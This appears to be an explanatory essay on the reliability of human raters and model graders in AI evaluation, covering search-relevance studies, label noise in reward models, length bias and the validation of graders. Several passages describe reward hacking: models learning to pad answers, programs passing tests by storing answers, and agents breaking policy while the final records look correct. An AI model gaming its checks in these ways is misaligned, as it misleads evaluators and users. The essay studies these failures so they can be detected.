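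- first model: −(0.6 ln 0.60 + 0.4 ln 0.40) = 0.67
- second model: −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 1.23

The first model scores better because it reflects how divided people were. But if three of the four dissenters hadn't read the comment, it scores better for reproducing their careless ratings. Plank acknowledges that distinguishing errors from legitimate variation is still an open problem, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants to keep all the disagreement.

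### Which approach suits which job

Prescriptive rules suit an organisation that has to act consistently on one standard. A social media company has to keep or remove a post for all its users, and an examination board has to give each student one grade. An AI company that has decided its model must refuse certain requests needs raters to apply that decision even if they disagree with it.

Descriptive ratings suit questions about what people think or like. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. A majority vote would discard the views of the people who may be most affected. But a panel of three can't represent a population. Another study they cite surveyed 641 people about toxic language but asked about only 15 posts.

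The worst choice is to leave the matter open, which Röttger and colleagues think most dataset creators had done. If three raters receive a vague question and no population to represent, their answers are neither a survey nor a consistent application of a rule. For the article about back pain, an employer could ask a strict question (does it make a false medical claim?) and an open one (would you find it useful?), and keep the answers separate. The employer would need to adjudicate disagreement about the first question, but disagreement about the second may be what it wanted to measure.

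### Whether one group of judges can replace another

Researchers who test search engines have long swapped judges to see what changes. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges were not experts and hadn't written the topics.

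The groups of judges often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Changing the judges also changed the search systems' scores and rankings by small but consistent amounts. Because such a difference is consistent, collecting more bronze ratings wouldn't remove it. Bailey and colleagues conclude that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts.

Non-experts did better in a later test. In *Repeatable and Reliable Search System Evaluation using Crowdsourcing* (Blanco, Halpin and colleagues, 2011), three Mechanical Turk workers judged each result. Every page of 12 items included two hidden gold questions, one with an obviously relevant result and one with an obviously irrelevant result. These caught three of the 65 workers answering at random or giving the same answer every time. Judgments from new workers six months later produced much the same ranking of the search systems, and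 the rankings were comparable to those from experts. The task probably helped, because each query named one particular thing, such as a restaurant, so judges rarely had to guess what the searcher wanted.

*On Judgments Obtained from a Commercial Search Engine* (Yilmaz, Kazai and colleagues, 2012) shows more clearly why that guess matters. It compared a search company's highly trained judges, untrained crowd workers, and judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using each group's ratings to rank the same search systems. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by subtracting the share of pairs in the opposite order from the share in the same order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are in the opposite order.

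| Groups compared | Tau, 2009 systems | Tau, 2010 systems |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and search company | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| NIST and crowd | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Search company and crowd | 0.93 | 0.78 |

In both years, the company's trained judges produced a ranking closer to the untrained crowd's than to NIST's. NIST's judges had descriptions of what each searcher wanted, while the other two groups had only the query. For 2010, both of those groups gave the top rating to quite a few documents that NIST judged irrelevant. Yilmaz and colleagues suspect that the descriptions had ruled out some meanings of the query. Training couldn't supply the information in those descriptions. The 2010 systems were also very similar in quality, so small differences could reorder them, which may be why tau fell for all three pairs.

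### Rankings that survive disagreement

Much of search research relies on Ellen Voorhees's 1990s finding that judges can disagree about individual documents and their judgments will still rank search systems in nearly the same order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this still holds. Eight search researchers rejudged results for 43 queries from a 2019 test, with two people on each query.

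The overlap between judgements was only 0.15, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's study, partly because the new judges had four grades of relevance instead of two and had to interpret bare queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one judge imagined the searcher as a patient's sibling, while another imagined someone who already knew the medical terms. Yet tau was 0.90, almost the same as Voorhees's 0.89.

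Rankings of systems can stay correct even when some individual ratings are wrong, because the errors partly cancel out and the rest usually affect every system. As in Goldberg's example of pet photos, the errors make the gap between two systems look smaller, but the better one still scores higher.

Parry and colleagues found exceptions among the newest systems. Some that used large language models, or had learned from them, dropped noticeably under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues think developers may have fitted their systems to the original judges' opinions, since researchers had reused this test for years. They also scored the new judges as if these were search engines, and the judges got 0.81 on the usual measure, while the best systems got between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher than the new judges would probably be matching the original judges' quirks instead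 of serving searchers better.

### When raters see the AI's answer first

Independent ratings can reveal where people and a model differ, but showing raters AI suggestions can remove that difference before anyone measures it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some of the 410 worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

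| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1 score) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong labels, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 gave the same labels in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people grading it. The conclusions about the conversations changed too. Without help, raters found four quotes in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data, but with suggestions they found 19.

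An employer's usual checks would have missed this. Raters given suggestions didn't work faster, and they felt more confident. They failed test questions about as often as other raters, but those questions were easy ones on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed. Measuring agreement between raters would have suggested that the ratings had improved.

Some of the suggestions may have correctly pointed out themes that raters had overlooked. In Amazon's experiment, people who saw an earlier answer with an explanation became more accurate. But the themes had no right answers to check against, as that experiment did, so Schroeder and colleagues can't tell whether raters were correcting their mistakes or deferring to the suggestions. They also used crowd workers, and experts might be harder to sway. If a company wants to know how good its model is, it should collect ratings before raters see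 the model's suggestions.

### Random error weakens a preference

AI companies use ratings to train reward models, often by showing raters two answers and asking which is better. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the reward model's scores for answers A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose A would win 80% of comparisons if nobody made a slip, and slips then flip a random 20% of the labels. A keeps 0.8 × 0.8 of the labels and gains 0.2 × 0.2 by mistake, for a total of 68%. In general, if p is the true preference and ε the share of labels flipped, the observed preference is:

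ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The preferred answer still gets most of the labels as long as ε is below one half. But the score difference that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the reward model learns a weaker preference. The employer also needs about 2.8 times as many ratings to distinguish the preference from a tie, because the preferred answer's lead over 50% has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 18.

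An employer who knows ε, the probability that a label is flipped, can correct for the flipped labels on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. In the example here, where ε = 0.2, the same idea recovers the true preference of 80% from the observed 68%, since (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero, and the labels contain no information about the true preference.

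Real error rates are hard to know, but the guide suggests that most are between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates rates of 3.6% for the public dataset HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. If 47.8% of labels were random flips, an 80% preference would appear in the data as 51%. Some of this estimated noise is probably disagreement between people who wanted different things.

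Several experiments added errors on purpose. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its ratings randomised chose the better answer 80.4% of the time on a standard test, close to its result with clean ratings. Accuracy fell to 75.7% with half the ratings randomised and to 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them randomised. Shifting the ratings systematically along the scale made little difference, so a uniformly harsh panel may do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the learning curve kept its general shape when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though the fit was looser. It suggests that more comparisons would average out the noise.

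Random error also does less obvious damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 10% of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in a routine check. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank more, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one. In the 80% example, the gap halves at 22%. As the labels got worse, the correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Half-swapped labels can't have trained the model to favor long answers, so that tendency presumably came from the model itself and took over when the labels carried no information.

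### A shared error can reverse it

Suppose 60% of users would prefer a short answer to a long one. The guidelines list many points that a good answer should mention, which leads half of the raters who would have chosen the short answer to choose the long one. The short answer now wins only 30% of comparisons, so the ranking is reversed, yet agreement between two raters rises from 52% to 58%. Collecting more ratings would make the employer more confident in the wrong ranking without correcting it.

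Calibration can give raters a shared bias even while making each of them more accurate. Suppose five of ten raters score long answers half a point too high and the other five score them half a point too low, so their average is correct. A calibration round then teaches all ten to add 0.3 points for length. Each rater is now closer to the truth and they agree perfectly, but the average is 0.3 points too high because their errors no longer cancel out. Gold questions won't reveal the problem if the person who wrote the answers followed the same guidelines.

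A reward model trained on these ratings will learn to add the 0.3 points. The next stage of training then reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. If finding a subtle mistake adds 0.2 points and an unnecessary paragraph adds 0.3, the model being trained will learn to pad its answers, even where no rater would have wanted the padding.

There is evidence for each step, but no single experiment has yet followed a calibration rule through all of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to learn systematic errors, and that collecting more data doesn't reliably prevent this. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training on human preferences greatly amplifies a slight bias towards long answers in the data.

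The same paper cites a study of training with written scoring criteria. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers grew longer during training. Longer answers met more of these criteria but no more of the criteria for leaving things out. Guidelines that list only what an answer should contain also favor longer answers, however well raters agree when applying them.

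*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and similar AI judges with features such as length and elaborate structure. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper traces the biases to the training data. But the bias doesn't always run the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models chose the correct solution to a school maths problem:

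| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was long, and the other two models did better when it was short. A company that assumed its reward model scored long answers too highly, and corrected for that, could therefore make the model less accurate.

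A preference for length isn't always an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail, and sometimes ask for it. Whether the ten raters' extra 0.3 points are a mistake depends on what users want, which agreement among raters can't show. Showing some of the same answers to users who have never read the guidelines would be a better test.

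Shared errors matter less when a company only wants to rank models. In *AudioJudge* (2025), AI judges of speech preferred longer responses, but this had little effect on how the systems ranked, because the bias didn't favour particular systems and mostly decided close cases. The same bias matters more once developers train a system on the judge's scores, because the system can learn to score higher by giving longer responses.

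### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check, such as a unit test or a word count, always gives the same verdict on the same output. Raters and model graders can judge more kinds of quality but are less predictable.

| | Deterministic check | Calibrated raters | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Complete | Varies between people and from day to day | Usually high |
| Coverage | Only what someone can write as a test | Most qualities that people can recognise | Broad, with blind spots |
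| Cost | Mostly in writing the test | High for every rating | Low for every rating |
| Gaming | Meeting the test but not its purpose | Pleasing or misleading the raters | Exploiting the grader's habits |

Im compared all three on the customer-service conversations described earlier. The deterministic check tested whether the agent had changed the customer's records when, and only when, the task called for a change. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, while the basic model grader passed all of them and a stronger grader passed six. When given the company's policy, the stronger grader caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that had gone well.

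The simple check would pass an agent that made the wrong change when some change was needed. In about 22% of conversations, weighted to represent the full set, it passed work that the human raters had judged wrong. The benchmark's own check was more thorough. It compared the final records with a stored correct version and matched the raters' verdicts on the task about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the model grader. But that check requires someone to prepare the correct records for each task, and a real customer's request doesn't come with them.

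An agent can behave badly and still produce the right final records. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agent's changes broke company policy although the final records were correct. Raters can notice that an agent skipped a required step if the guidelines tell them to check the steps as well as the outcome.

Model graders are cheap enough to use on everything. Im spent about $88 generating and grading 2,160 conversations, or about four cents each. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that human ratings for their voice agent cost roughly 100 times as much as AI ratings.

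A system trained on any of these scores may learn to score well without doing the task properly. If a unit test tries only three inputs, a program can pass by storing three answers. An answer can meet a word limit by leaving out a necessary safety warning. These problems are easier to fix than a bias in human ratings, because once someone notices one, they can add a test and run it on every old output at almost no cost, whereas re-rating those outputs would mean paying the raters again.

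### Validating a model grader against people

Companies usually validate a model grader by having people score a sample of outputs and measuring how often the grader matches them. Mistakes in the human labels lower this match rate, just as wrong gold answers lower a good rater's score. If the labels on yes/no questions are right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a grader that is right 90% of the time matches 74% of the labels. A perfect grader matches 80%, so a company that required an 85% match would reject it. If the company knows how often the labels are wrong, it can work back from the 74% match to the grader's true accuracy of 90%.

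Shared errors make the comparison misleading in the other direction. Suppose the raters are wrong on 20% of items because their guidelines overvalue length. A grader with the same bias matches them every time, so it scores 20 points higher on agreement than a perfect grader. The company will choose the biased grader and use it to score far more answers than the raters could.

Unreliable human ratings can also make the standard too easy to meet. Sayyad and colleagues compared an AI model with three calibrated raters of voice recordings. On five of eight qualities, the model's average correlation with the raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with one another. Sayyad and colleagues take this as evidence that the model could serve as a fourth rater. But for speech clarity, the raters' correlation with one another was 0.01, so a machine that gave random scores, with an average correlation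 of zero, would also come within 0.07.

On policy compliance, Im's human raters agreed poorly before adjudication. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched about 69% of the final labels, and none of the automatic methods did better. The methods may all be bad at judging compliance, but the labels may also be too unreliable to show which method is best.

The sample and the model used for validation also matter. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) built a system that draws charts from data and describes what they show, a task with no deterministic check. They wrote three sets of grading instructions and compared each with the preferences of four experts. The harshest set matched best on the main dataset, with an average tau of 0.55, so the grader and an expert ordered roughly 22% of pairs differently. They then used this grader as a substitute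 for the truth, and reported that their method raised the average score it gave from 61.64 to 65.86.

The experts had compared reports from across the whole range of scores, which are easier to tell apart than the good reports the grader later had to choose among. The researchers also used GPT-4o for the comparison with experts but GPT-4.1-nano for the main experiment. When Sayyad and colleagues replaced their grader with a newer model, it ranked recordings about as well as before but scored several qualities much lower, so any pass mark set for the old grader would have been wrong.

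One way around the errors in human ratings is to plant known faults. Sayyad and colleagues deliberately damaged good recordings. When they clipped the sound so that it distorted, the human raters' average score for audio clarity fell on all eight recordings tested, while the AI model's clarity score didn't fall on any of them. The model did give lower scores for other qualities, such as how natural the voice sounded. The raters' clarity scores on ordinary recordings were too inconsistent to have revealed that the model's clarity scores didn't reflect this distortion.
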